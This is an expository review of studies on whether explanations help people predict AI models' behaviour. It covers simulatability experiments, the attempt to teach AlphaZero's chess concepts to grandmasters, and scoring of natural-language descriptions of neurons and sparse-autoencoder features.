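Changing the input and asking people what the model will do tests more directly whether they know what its answer depends on. Hase and Bansal (2020) did this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with two networks. One classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two students with some training in computer science or statistics took part.

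In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's answers and predicted its answers to new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the test. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, its true label, the network's answer and an altered version of the input, and predicted the network's answer to the altered version. They later repeated this with explanations of the original answers. The researchers balanced the inputs so that the network's right and wrong answers were equally common in each category. The network's answer changed after half of the alterations.

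Before seeing explanations, students were right about 70% of the time in the forward test and 63% in the counterfactual test. The researchers tried five kinds of explanation. Only two improvements were statistically significant:

- LIME, which lists the features that matter most near a given input and gives each a weight, raised accuracy on the personal records by 11 percentage points.
- Prototype explanations, which show the most similar case from a stored set, raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 10 points.

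The researchers grouped the same responses first by type of data and then by type of test, which gave 20 comparisons. We would expect about one to be significant by chance, so the two significant results are weak evidence. The study was also too small to detect modest benefits, so the other explanations may have helped too. Colin and colleagues also object that students always took the test without explanations first, so practice might account for some of the improvement.

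One of the altered reviews shows why an explanation of the network's original answer may not be enough to predict its new one. The network rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the network rated it as negative. From one explanation, students could learn that "bittersweet" was enough for a positive answer, but not what the network would answer without it. After seeing explanations of various kinds, 7 of 13 students predicted the change, about as many as we would expect from guessing.

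The counterfactual test may also reintroduce the known-label problem. An altered review still sounds positive or negative, so a student can read it and predict that the network will label it the same way. The network was about 81% accurate on ordinary reviews, so this might work fairly often. Balancing the original reviews doesn't prevent this, because the altered ones have no recorded true label to balance.

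### What newer tests have found

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used the design of Colin's study with 465 people to test a different kind of explanation. Their system picks out a few internal features that are enough to produce the network's answer. It then blurs parts of the picture to find a region that switches a feature off when blurred, and highlights that region.

| Task | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with VisionLogic | Utility |
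| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Husky or wolf | 68% | 85% | 1.25 |
| Otter or beaver | 89% | 98% | 1.10 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 86% | 84% | 0.98 |

On huskies, people with these explanations did significantly better than everyone else. On otters and beavers, they significantly outperformed people who saw two other kinds of concept explanation, but Geng and colleagues report no significant advantage over people who saw none. Again, no method helped on the foxes.

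People without explanations averaged 86% here, compared with 60% in Colin's fox task, where half of the network's answers were wrong. They may have learned the network's patterns quickly, but if most of its answers were right, they could also have scored this well by naming the animals. The same doubt applies to the otter and beaver scores. When people already score 89%, an explanation can't raise their scores much.

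Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided known labels. Their 200 participants saw wiggly curves and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. There was no AI. The researchers had added a peak to every class A curve and a valley to every class B curve, each at a random place among natural-looking ups and downs. A heatmap highlighted where the peak or valley was. People practiced on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. The heatmap stayed on during the test, but it didn't reveal the answer because it didn't show whether the feature was a peak or a valley.

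For some people, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that it only partly covered the right place.

| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Average accuracy | Agreed that they understood the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

(At 85%, average accuracy was 63%, and the study couldn't establish whether this was a real drop from 69%.)

The average of 69% combines two groups. Of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, a score that guessing would produce less than 1% of the time. Many of the others were near chance. When asked what pattern the AI used, 12 of the 23 good predictors correctly named peaks or valleys, nine named something else and two named nothing.

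Of the 14 people with fully correct heatmaps who named the right pattern, 12 predicted the AI's answers well, but about half of the good predictors didn't name it. Baer and colleagues point out that shapes in a curve are hard to describe. Someone who wrote that the AI followed the "trend" may have been looking at the right peak and describing it badly. As in the grammar experiments, a single question at the end may have missed some of what people knew.

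Many newer studies test language models instead of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of running human studies on a large scale, and warns that language models can predict the classifier's answers without using the explanations. A language model that already expects the right answer is in the same position as Hana.

The results can also depend on which substitute the researchers choose. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), language models explained their own unusual behavior, and five other models used the explanations to predict answers to altered prompts. The explanations didn't help. After the researchers trained the first models to explain themselves, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse, so it's hard to infer how a person would have done. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict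 Model Behavior?* (2026) tests both people and language models before and after they see the explanations.

### Written features and self-ratings

In *I-CEE*, Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023) collected predictions, written descriptions and self-ratings from the same people. Their method estimates which distinctions a person already makes, then selects example pictures and heatmaps to teach the ones they miss. The study compared this method with an earlier one, Bayesian Teaching, with 50 people in each group. Participants did one task with four kinds of road sign and another with four species of auklet, a seabird. In each task, they studied 20 examples, wrote down the features they were using to predict the network's answers, and predicted its answers to 15 new pictures. The examples stayed on the screen throughout.

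On road signs, the new method improved predictions by 11.5%. On birds, it made no significant difference overall. The network had misclassified six of the 15 test birds. For those six, people predicted its answer 46.3% of the time with the new method and 40.3% with the old one. The difference is about one more correct prediction for every three people, and the paper reports no significance test for it.

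Someone who always gave the true species would have scored zero on these six pictures, and both groups did much better than that. But this doesn't prove they had learned what the network was using. A bird photographed from an awkward angle may look like another species to both a person and a network, just as one misleading photograph fooled all five professional chick sexers.

The written descriptions could have helped settle this, but Rong and colleagues only counted words and looked at how much people agreed. With the new method, about 68% of people mentioned the head for the rhinoceros auklet, and about 20% mentioned the belly for the least auklet. With the old method, answers for the least auklet were more scattered. The researchers took the greater agreement as further evidence that people understood the network better.

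People's agreement on a body part is weak evidence that the network depends on it, because people who look at similar heatmaps tend to name the same part either way. The rhinoceros auklet also has a horn on its bill, so people might mention its head without having learned anything about the network. The researchers could have covered the head in each picture and checked whether the network's answer changed.

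"Head" is also not a rule that another person could follow, since all four species have heads. To measure rule fidelity, the researchers would have needed descriptions of what about the head matters. The written answers, at least as the researchers counted them, had the same weakness as Colin's heatmaps, which showed where to look but not what to look for.

For the self-ratings, people rated seven statements from 1 to 7. The new method got significantly higher ratings on road signs but not on birds (5.14 against 5.02), which matches the overall prediction results. People gave these fairly favorable ratings on the bird task even though they predicted fewer than half of the network's mistakes. One statement was that they could explain a new picture much as the machine would, which the researchers could have tested by asking them to do it.

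The other studies give stronger reasons to distrust self-ratings. Hase and Bansal's students rated how well each explanation showed why the network gave its answer, but higher ratings didn't reliably go with better predictions. In Baer's study, more than a third of the people with the least accurate heatmaps agreed that they understood the AI, although their group's predictions were barely better than guessing. Even with fully correct heatmaps, ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy among the people who predicted less well. An experimenter relying on the ratings would have had trouble finding the people who needed more help.

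We would expect this from people's overconfidence about helicopters and bicycles, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth. A heatmap may encourage the same illusion. If it highlights a fox's ears, the viewer can easily think of a reason ears would matter and feel that the network makes sense. Trying to predict the network's next answer tests that feeling. Buçinca and colleagues warned in 2020 that prediction tests can also mislead, because they may not show how well people make decisions with an AI's help.

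### Changing the snow and keeping the dog

On the dependence view, predicting altered cases is good evidence of understanding only if the alterations are well chosen. Suppose we replace the grass in a picture of a husky with snow. Ivan predicts the network's answer will change to "wolf", and Hana predicts it will stay the same. If we instead keep the grass and replace the husky with a wolf, Hana expects the answer to change and Ivan doesn't. Ivan is right both times. These two pictures are enough to tell their predictions apart, so we don't have to wait for the network to make a mistake.

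Each of these alterations changes one thing, and one of them shouldn't change the answer. Hase and Bansal's alterations often changed several words at once, so a student could correctly predict the result without knowing which word mattered. Colin's husky pictures come closer to changing one thing at a time, because the animal and the background didn't always go together, but the pictures also differed in many other ways.

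Even Ivan may be wrong about what the label depends on. Snow is white, and the network might respond to any large white area. He would then be right about both altered pictures but wrong about a husky on white sand, and a test would reveal this mistake only if someone thought to include such a picture. A defender of the dependence view can accept this and say that Ivan understands part of the concept. He knows that the background matters and the animal doesn't, but he has misjudged which feature of the background matters.

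The same method could test what the 11 people in Baer's study who predicted well but didn't name the right pattern had understood. An experimenter could turn the highlighted peak into a valley and leave the rest of the curve alone, then restore the peak and change the curve somewhere else. Someone who expected the AI's answer to change only in the first case would have grasped what the answer depended on, even if they had called it a "trend".

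## AlphaZero's chess concepts taught to four grandmasters

Nobody would want to adopt the husky network's concept, which relied on the background, but chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for decades and may use ideas that would improve a grandmaster's play. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas inside AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. A revised version appeared in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

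### Knowledge that one agent can pass to another

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It counts as knowledge if it helps with some task, and as a unit if it contains nothing irrelevant. They test whether something is a concept by checking whether one agent can pass it to another and whether the second agent then does better at the task. In their everyday example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to pick out the beaks of birds.

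This definition is close to the performance view, because a learner only has to do better on unseen cases, without naming the concept or giving reasons. But the improvement has to come from the concept, not from something else the learner picked up during the lesson. Most doubts about the human study are about this condition.

### Finding directions inside the network

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers. One of the layers Schut and colleagues used produces 16,384. They assume that a concept corresponds to a second list, with a weight for each number in the first. The weighted sum scores how strongly the position shows the concept. Suppose a layer produced only three numbers, which are (2, 5, 1) after a good move and (2, 3, 4) after a poor one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 and 3, so they rank the good move higher.

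The researchers collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, AlphaZero's search gives a best line of play and several weaker ones. They looked for weights that score the best line above the weaker ones at every step, and minimized the weights' total size so that most would be zero. A concept found this way applies to a plan several moves long rather than to a single position.

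Two filters then removed most of the candidates. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to a student, a version of AlphaZero saved partway through training that agreed with the teacher's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested for novelty. It kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept's weights more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games could, and it removed 27.1% of the remainder. About 1.7% of the original candidates passed both filters.

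The novelty filter compares games, so it can't show that grandmasters don't know an idea. They might know it well and seldom play it.

As a control, the researchers trained other copies of the student network on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These copies improved much less on the concept's positions. But the copies taught with the concept's positions also improved more on random positions, so at least part of what they learned was useful well beyond the concept.

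*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) extended this kind of search to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. The extracted features separated good lines from bad ones only weakly, and a simple classifier that used them to identify positions from the best line was right about 58% of the time. Some features also seemed to encode particular memorized lines. Poupart used a different technique, so this doesn't refute the AlphaZero results, but it shows why it was important to test candidate concepts on new positions.

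### From 13 puzzles to 24

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, names the four grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The researchers kept the grandmasters' answers anonymous. Each puzzle was a position that illustrated one of the concepts, and the solution was AlphaZero's continuation.

The players worked at home. They had two hours to solve a set of puzzles, spent an hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and then had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. They also wrote down their thoughts. Nobody gave them a name or rule for any concept, or told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

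Three of the players studied three concepts each and the fourth studied four, with four puzzles per concept in each set.

| Player | Solved before studying AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

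The 2023 version gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which is 7 out of 16. The journal version gives it as 7 out of 15 but still lists the gain as 6 percentage points, which fits a total of 16. Either way, this player solved one more puzzle than before.

All four grandmasters improved, but the journal version overstates how precise the result is. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Any set of gains and losses that fits those counts has a standard error of at least 0.30, so the reported error can't be right, and the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. A gain that large would still be unlikely by chance, but the calculation treats the 13 concept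 scores as independent, when they came from only four people.

The results for single concepts are much weaker evidence. For one concept, Schut and colleagues point to a player who solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four others after it. The researchers split the puzzles at random, so a player who could solve exactly two of the eight without any teaching would still get this result about 21% of the time (3 in 14).

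The puzzles were split at random, so the later ones had no built-in tendency to be easier, but they could still have been easier by chance. Normally, half of the players would start with each set to cancel out any difference in difficulty. That wasn't possible here because each grandmaster had different concepts. Schut and colleagues have published all the puzzles, so other grandmasters could still try the later ones without the lesson. If they also got about 47%, easier puzzles would explain the improvement.

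General practice is a less likely explanation, because grandmasters have spent much of their lives solving chess puzzles and two more hours should make little difference. But they had much less experience with puzzles chosen because AlphaZero and a weaker version of it picked different moves.

### Moves the players saw and rejected

In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural move, putting White's bishop on e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The detour changes only the position of Black's pawn, but this matters in one line where White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade. White stands better after the trade if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is exposed, but is losing if the pawn is still on h7.

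The article on Lichess expresses doubt that grandmasters miss AlphaZero's moves because the concepts are unfamiliar. It suggests that strong players often know an idea and see it in a position, but miss a critical move several steps later or misjudge which of two ideas matters more. AlphaZero calculates much better than any person, so a player who shares its concept may still choose a different move.

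The players' notes give this objection some support. Schut and colleagues report that players sometimes named AlphaZero's move and then rejected it. Such an answer gets the same score as one from a player who never thought of the move, so the score understates what the players had noticed. These players resemble Ben in the two-cue example, who added both cues but set his threshold too high.

The notes also describe a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move but missed finer points of the plan behind it. To guard against lucky answers, the researchers counted a right move with wrong reasoning as incorrect. But an answer with sound but incomplete reasoning can still earn full credit, even if the player didn't understand the whole plan. Because the rule also makes the score partly a matter of judgment, it would be safest if the grader didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the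 lesson.

In many of their other comments, the grandmasters praised the ideas as "clever" or "very nice". They also described some moves as "something new" or "not natural". These remarks are some evidence that the ideas were unfamiliar, but not that the players had learned them. One player still found an idea "hard to spot" after seeing AlphaZero's solution.

A player's comment on another puzzle for the same concept as the bishop puzzle is more informative. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the player explained that a quiet queen move stops a black knight from reaching a good square, protects a pawn and prepares a later pawn advance. This player could follow the plan and give reasons for it, which are two of the abilities on Hills's list. But the player gave reasons only for this position, without explaining what it has in common with the bishop puzzle. Someone who had learned the shared concept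 should be able to make some use of that connection.

Schut and colleagues found the connection hard to state too. They describe the concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and defensive goals, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. They admit that it may not be clear what the examples share. Their description would also fit many ordinary games, so nobody could measure its rule fidelity by following it. They argue that any description in existing words will make a new concept sound familiar, and that the concept may need a word of its own. That may be right, but it leaves the scores as nearly the only evidence that the players learned a concept.

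### A new concept or a taste for odd moves

In the journal version, Schut and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the scores, that the lesson may have prepared the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. The researchers reply that top players already look for such moves all the time, so a lesson should affect them less than it would weaker players.

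The rejected moves make this reply less convincing, because a player can search for odd moves and still be reluctant to play them. Suppose the grandmasters notice AlphaZero's move in half of the puzzles, both before and after the lesson. At first they reject half of the moves they notice, so they score 25%. They then see a dozen puzzles in which the odd-looking move was right. If they now play almost every such move they notice, they can match the actual rise from 25% to 47% without learning a new concept.

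This strategy works better on these puzzles than it would in a real game. The researchers wanted ideas that are rare in human play, so the natural move was probably best in few of the test positions. Similarly, if the network had misclassified all of Hana's test pictures, she could do well by naming the other animal each time.

A general willingness to play strange moves can still help a player. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues as showing that human Go players improved after AlphaGo by breaking away from traditional strategies. But a grandmaster who has become more willing to play strange moves hasn't necessarily learned any of the 13 concepts.

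Three kinds of test position would help to tell the two explanations apart:

| Test positions | If players learned the concept | If players only became readier to play odd moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New puzzles on a concept they studied | Scores rise | Scores rise |
| Equally odd puzzles on a concept they didn't study | Scores change little | Scores rise |
| Positions that look similar but where the natural move is best | Scores stay the same or rise | Scores fall |

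The grandmasters took only the test in the first row. The test in the second row would have needed no extra players, because the grandmaster with four concepts could have studied AlphaZero's lines for two of them and then solved new puzzles on all four. Some players could also study AlphaZero's lines for random positions, as in the control for the student network. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess-teaching study with even closer controls. Learners were taught two basic tactics, forks and pins, through recommended moves with no explanation, a placebo explanation or an explanation they could act on. The placebo has the same purpose as the irrelevant maps in Colin's husky task.

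A control group would have to be large. If half of the grandmasters' improvement came from willingness to play odd moves, a control group would score about 36%, compared with the taught group's 47%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a study would need roughly 310 puzzles in each condition, or 26 players solving 12 each. There aren't enough players this strong, so a study would probably have to use ordinary grandmasters or masters. Schut and colleagues warn that such players may need a different kind of teaching.

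The bishop puzzle could provide a test for the third row. An experimenter could show a player the position just before the queen sacrifice, once with Black's pawn on h6 and once with it on h7. A player who knew what the sacrifice depended on would play it only with the pawn on h6, while one who had merely come to like spectacular sacrifices would play it both times. Grandmasters might find the answer by calculating each line, so the experimenter should allow only a few seconds per position.

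A test could also require more distant transfer. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues analyzed only standard chess positions. It uses Chess960, in which the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, to test whether a program retains its concepts without familiar patterns. The program it studies is rated about 2750 in standard chess, a level few people have ever reached, but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960. Before giving players a test of this kind, the experimenter would have to check that the program's own answers were still good enough to score the players against.

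The grandmasters may still have learned the concepts. They agreed with AlphaZero more often after an hour with its lines, and learning something about the concepts is a reasonable explanation. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study. They also write that the results suggest players could "learn and apply" the concepts, which is fair if it means that this is possible. In the journal abstract they go further and say the study shows that machine-guided teaching is possible at the highest human level. The missing controls matter for that claim.

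Later researchers have mostly built on the search for concepts instead of repeating the teaching experiment. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the AlphaZero work pioneering and notes that few studies have tried to use the knowledge in such programs to teach people.

### Rules for chess ideas

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, used a different method, which produces rules anyone can check. They asked language models to explain why the chess program Stockfish rates one move above another. Each explanation is a rule, written as a short computer program, that returns "true" or "false" for any position. It should return "true" for positions that follow from the better move and "false" for positions that follow from the worse one.

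A rule can pass that test by coincidence. The rule "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the examples but had little to do with who was winning. Press and Golubev therefore added "nearby negatives", positions reached when the player starts along the better line but later makes a mistake and loses the advantage. These look much like the good positions and still have the pawn on d6, so the rule misclassifies them.

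The researchers tested each rule on 24 new positions: eight good ones, eight bad ones and eight nearby negatives. A rule's score was its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups. When the researchers simply asked eight language models for rules, the models' average scores ranged from 3% to 17%. The averages rose to between 17% and 30% with the researchers' own method, in which a model proposes general chess ideas and tests them on 200,000 positions before using them to explain a move. The rules only had to separate good positions from bad ones, not describe Stockfish's internal reasoning, but most still failed on at least one group.

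Fifteen titled players, all below grandmaster rank, then compared pairs of explanations without seeing the scores. They preferred the higher-scoring one in 61% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 72%. On questions where everyone who answered agreed, the figure was 78%, with an even wider interval. So strong players' opinions of an explanation are only loosely related to whether it holds up in new positions. The grandmasters' praise for AlphaZero's ideas deserves similar caution, since a plan can seem clever to someone who wouldn't know when to use it again.

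## Written descriptions of what a network's units detect

Press and Golubev's rules for chess ideas were computer programs, but researchers who study the inside of language models mostly write theirs in English. They test a rule by giving it to a reader, usually another language model, that has only the rule to work from.

A language model contains many thousands of units, often called neurons. As the model processes a text, each unit produces a number, its activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). A unit that is active on some tokens and inactive on others distinguishes between them, so we can ask what its concept is, just as we can for a whole classifier.

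Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the search for an answer. Their method has three steps:

1. The researchers run many texts through the model and pick those that activate a unit most strongly. A second, larger model reads these texts with their activations and writes a short description of what the unit responds to.
2. A model that has only the description predicts the unit's activation on each token of some other texts.
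3. The researchers compare the predictions with the real activations. The score is the correlation between them, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated.

GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL and then predicted their activations from the descriptions. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that GPT-4 received, for each neuron, the 20 texts out of 50,000 that activated that neuron most. The prediction step resembles the grammar experiments in which untrained partners followed learners' instructions. The prediction score is a kind of rule fidelity, though the score also falls if the predicting model misreads a good rule.

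### Six snippets

Suppose a unit responds to words for cutting food. The table shows its activation on the verb in six snippets, and what a reader might predict from three different descriptions. (A real test uses every token.)

| Snippet | Real activation | "Cutting food" | "Cutting" | "Chopping vegetables" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| chopped the carrots | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| sliced an onion | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
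| diced the ham | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| trimmed the hedge | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| missed the train | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| signed the letter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

"Cutting" is too broad and leads to a false positive on the hedge. "Chopping vegetables" is too narrow and excludes the ham. Even the right description scores slightly below 1, because the reader can't tell from it that carrots activate the unit more than ham does.

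If "painted the fence" replaces the text about trimming a hedge, the score for "cutting" rises to 0.96, the same as for the right description. Few texts mention trimming a hedge, so a small random sample will usually contain none, and the test will then fail to show that "cutting" is too broad.

### High scores and many errors

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's shorter account, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 but the vast majority scored poorly. The average score in one layer was 0.147. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Atkinson and Feucht report that a later system, SASC, outscored human writers on its own measure when describing features of another model, BERT.

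In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions (the precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the text that made the neurons fire (the recall). One neuron, described as detecting days of the week, fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday.

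One explanation for the high scores on Bills's test is that it rarely penalizes descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and the description says "2000 and 2001". The test used the five texts that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%. The description will therefore nearly always get a perfect score, although half of what it covers is wrong.

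Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas GPT-4 had written its descriptions from the examples that activated each neuron most strongly. This difference may explain some of the low recall, since a description of strong responses needn't cover weak ones. It doesn't explain the low precision, because those neurons didn't respond at all to phrases that fitted their descriptions.

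They also tested whether the described neurons affect what the model does. Suppose the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers run it on the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023, record a neuron's activation, and insert that value while the model processes the original sentence. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001. No single neuron had such an effect in any of their tasks, so they changed groups of neurons with similar descriptions. Choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers. Choosing neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words worked much better.

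A reader could know exactly when a unit fires and still be wrong about what the model uses it for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on periods. The model might use it to capitalize the next word or to help count sentences.

The wording of a description can also be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Over 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it's hard to say what "pizza and related food items" leaves out. Two careful readers could follow such a rule and give different labels, so it has no single rule fidelity. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, an approach Press and Golubev later took for chess.

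### A neuron with three meanings

Even a description that passes a fair test may hold only for one collection of texts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221. The top sentences from questions on the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In those from novels, somebody was taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

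The illusion was common. Across four collections, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Two annotators also looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the top sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons' activations. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a special meaning.

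Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this happens because BERT represents similar sentences by similar lists of numbers, and sentences from one collection mostly resemble each other more than they resemble those from another. The ten sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a topic. In a different collection, the furthest sentences will be different and may share another topic.

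A test on held-out Quora questions would probably have seemed to confirm that neuron 221 responds to questions about songs. As with the striped discs, the error appears only when the test cases come from a different source.

### Describing sparse features

Researchers now describe features more often than neurons, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that turns a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, then approximately rebuilds the activations from that list. For any one input, nearly all the numbers are zero. Each position in the list is a feature. Features tend to be easier to describe than neurons, but there can be millions of them.

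Predicting a number for every token of every text is expensive, so researchers often use two simpler tests. In detection, the judge reads a description and a text and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in the text. In fuzzing, the judge reads a text with some tokens marked and assesses whether they fit the description. The research group EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could describe 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

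Two descriptions can have the same detection accuracy but lead to different kinds of mistakes. In the example with six snippets, "cutting" and "chopping vegetables" each give five right answers out of six, but "cutting" produces a false positive and "chopping vegetables" produces a miss. Reporting precision and recall separately would show this difference.

A judge may also do well without needing the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a public site that stores feature descriptions. Texts that activate a feature were usually 17 tokens long with the strongest activation in the middle, so the ninth token was nearly always marked. In the other texts it almost never was. The rule "say yes if the ninth token is marked" reached 97.9% accuracy, while the language models that had read the descriptions reached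 83.8%. (The site hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code.)

Chen found no sign that the models were using this shortcut, although few test items could have revealed it. To check whether the descriptions helped, Chen had a model predict activations on extracts of ordinary text cut at random places. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them among the features. The descriptions therefore contained information, but the predictions were far from exact.

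In another test, a language model writes new texts that fit the description, and researchers check whether those texts activate the feature. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature that Neuronpedia described as relating to coding and web development. A text about HTML written from that description did not activate the feature at all. Their own system described the feature as references to the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a text written from this description activated it strongly.

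This is a good way to catch descriptions that are too broad, but it can't catch ones that are too narrow. Texts written from "chopping vegetables" would all activate the food-cutting unit, so nobody would find out that it also responds to cutting ham.

A description can also be accurate and still fail to identify its feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that experts had labeled by hand in two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels and gave 101 features the same one, "plural nouns". According to the experts' notes, some of these features respond in algebra or in scientific writing, which the label leaves out.

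McCann proposes testing a description against a feature's closest neighbors. The judge sees one text that activates only this feature and one that activates only a neighbor, and picks the one that fits the description better. "Plural nouns" would score about 50% if it described both features equally well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a related test, with texts on which the described feature does not fire but a similar one does. But some shared descriptions may be harmless. Two features in different layers might fire on the same texts and differ only in how they affect what the model does next. An accurate description of when they fire should then be the same for both.

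### Tests with human readers

Few of these scores involve people. *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) is an exception. It trained sparse autoencoders on systems that search medical texts. A language model described the features, and five medical experts used 30 of the descriptions to judge whether each feature would fire on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30 passages, and the other three were false negatives.

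The score is high, but the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the best interpretability scores. Averaging also helps, as it did for Levenson's flock of pigeons, so a single expert might do worse. The experts also may not have needed to learn anything. The system described one feature as responding to texts about bone tissue and its regeneration, which a doctor can already recognize. A harder test would use passages about bone that don't activate the feature.

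In another of the system's examples, a feature labeled "pandemic impact" fired on a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life. Perhaps it responds to the impact of illness more generally, in which case an expert who trusted the label would have predicted the wrong answer in such a test. The descriptions also worked less well on other collections of medical texts. When a language model used them to predict firing, the correlation was 0.44 on the original collection and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five others.

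*C²R* (2026) directly compares human and model judges. Three people repeated the describing and judging for 30 features, making 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, and the paper concludes that the model is a suitable substitute. But agreement can be this high mainly because most of the cases are easy. The scores derived from people and from the model had a correlation of 0.74, so almost half of the variation in one is unexplained by the other.

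In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), people worked out the concept for themselves. They saw five pictures with a feature's activations, described what the feature responded to, such as bare branches or water, and then predicted its activations on ten pictures. This design could have shown whether people can predict the activations of a feature they can't describe. However, the researchers removed participants whose descriptions were missing or very vague for both features, and these were the people who might have had such implicit knowledge.

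### New words for machine concepts

All of these descriptions use existing words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this will often fail because people and machines divide up the world differently. Their example is a neuron that OpenAI researchers found in 2017 and called the "sentiment neuron". That name encourages people to assume the neuron matches their own idea of sentiment. A new name, such as sentiment-M, would remind them that they still have to find out what the neuron responds to.

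A good new word is also specific enough to be informative and general enough to be useful in many situations. It can combine with other words, so people can ask for something that has one machine concept but lacks another.

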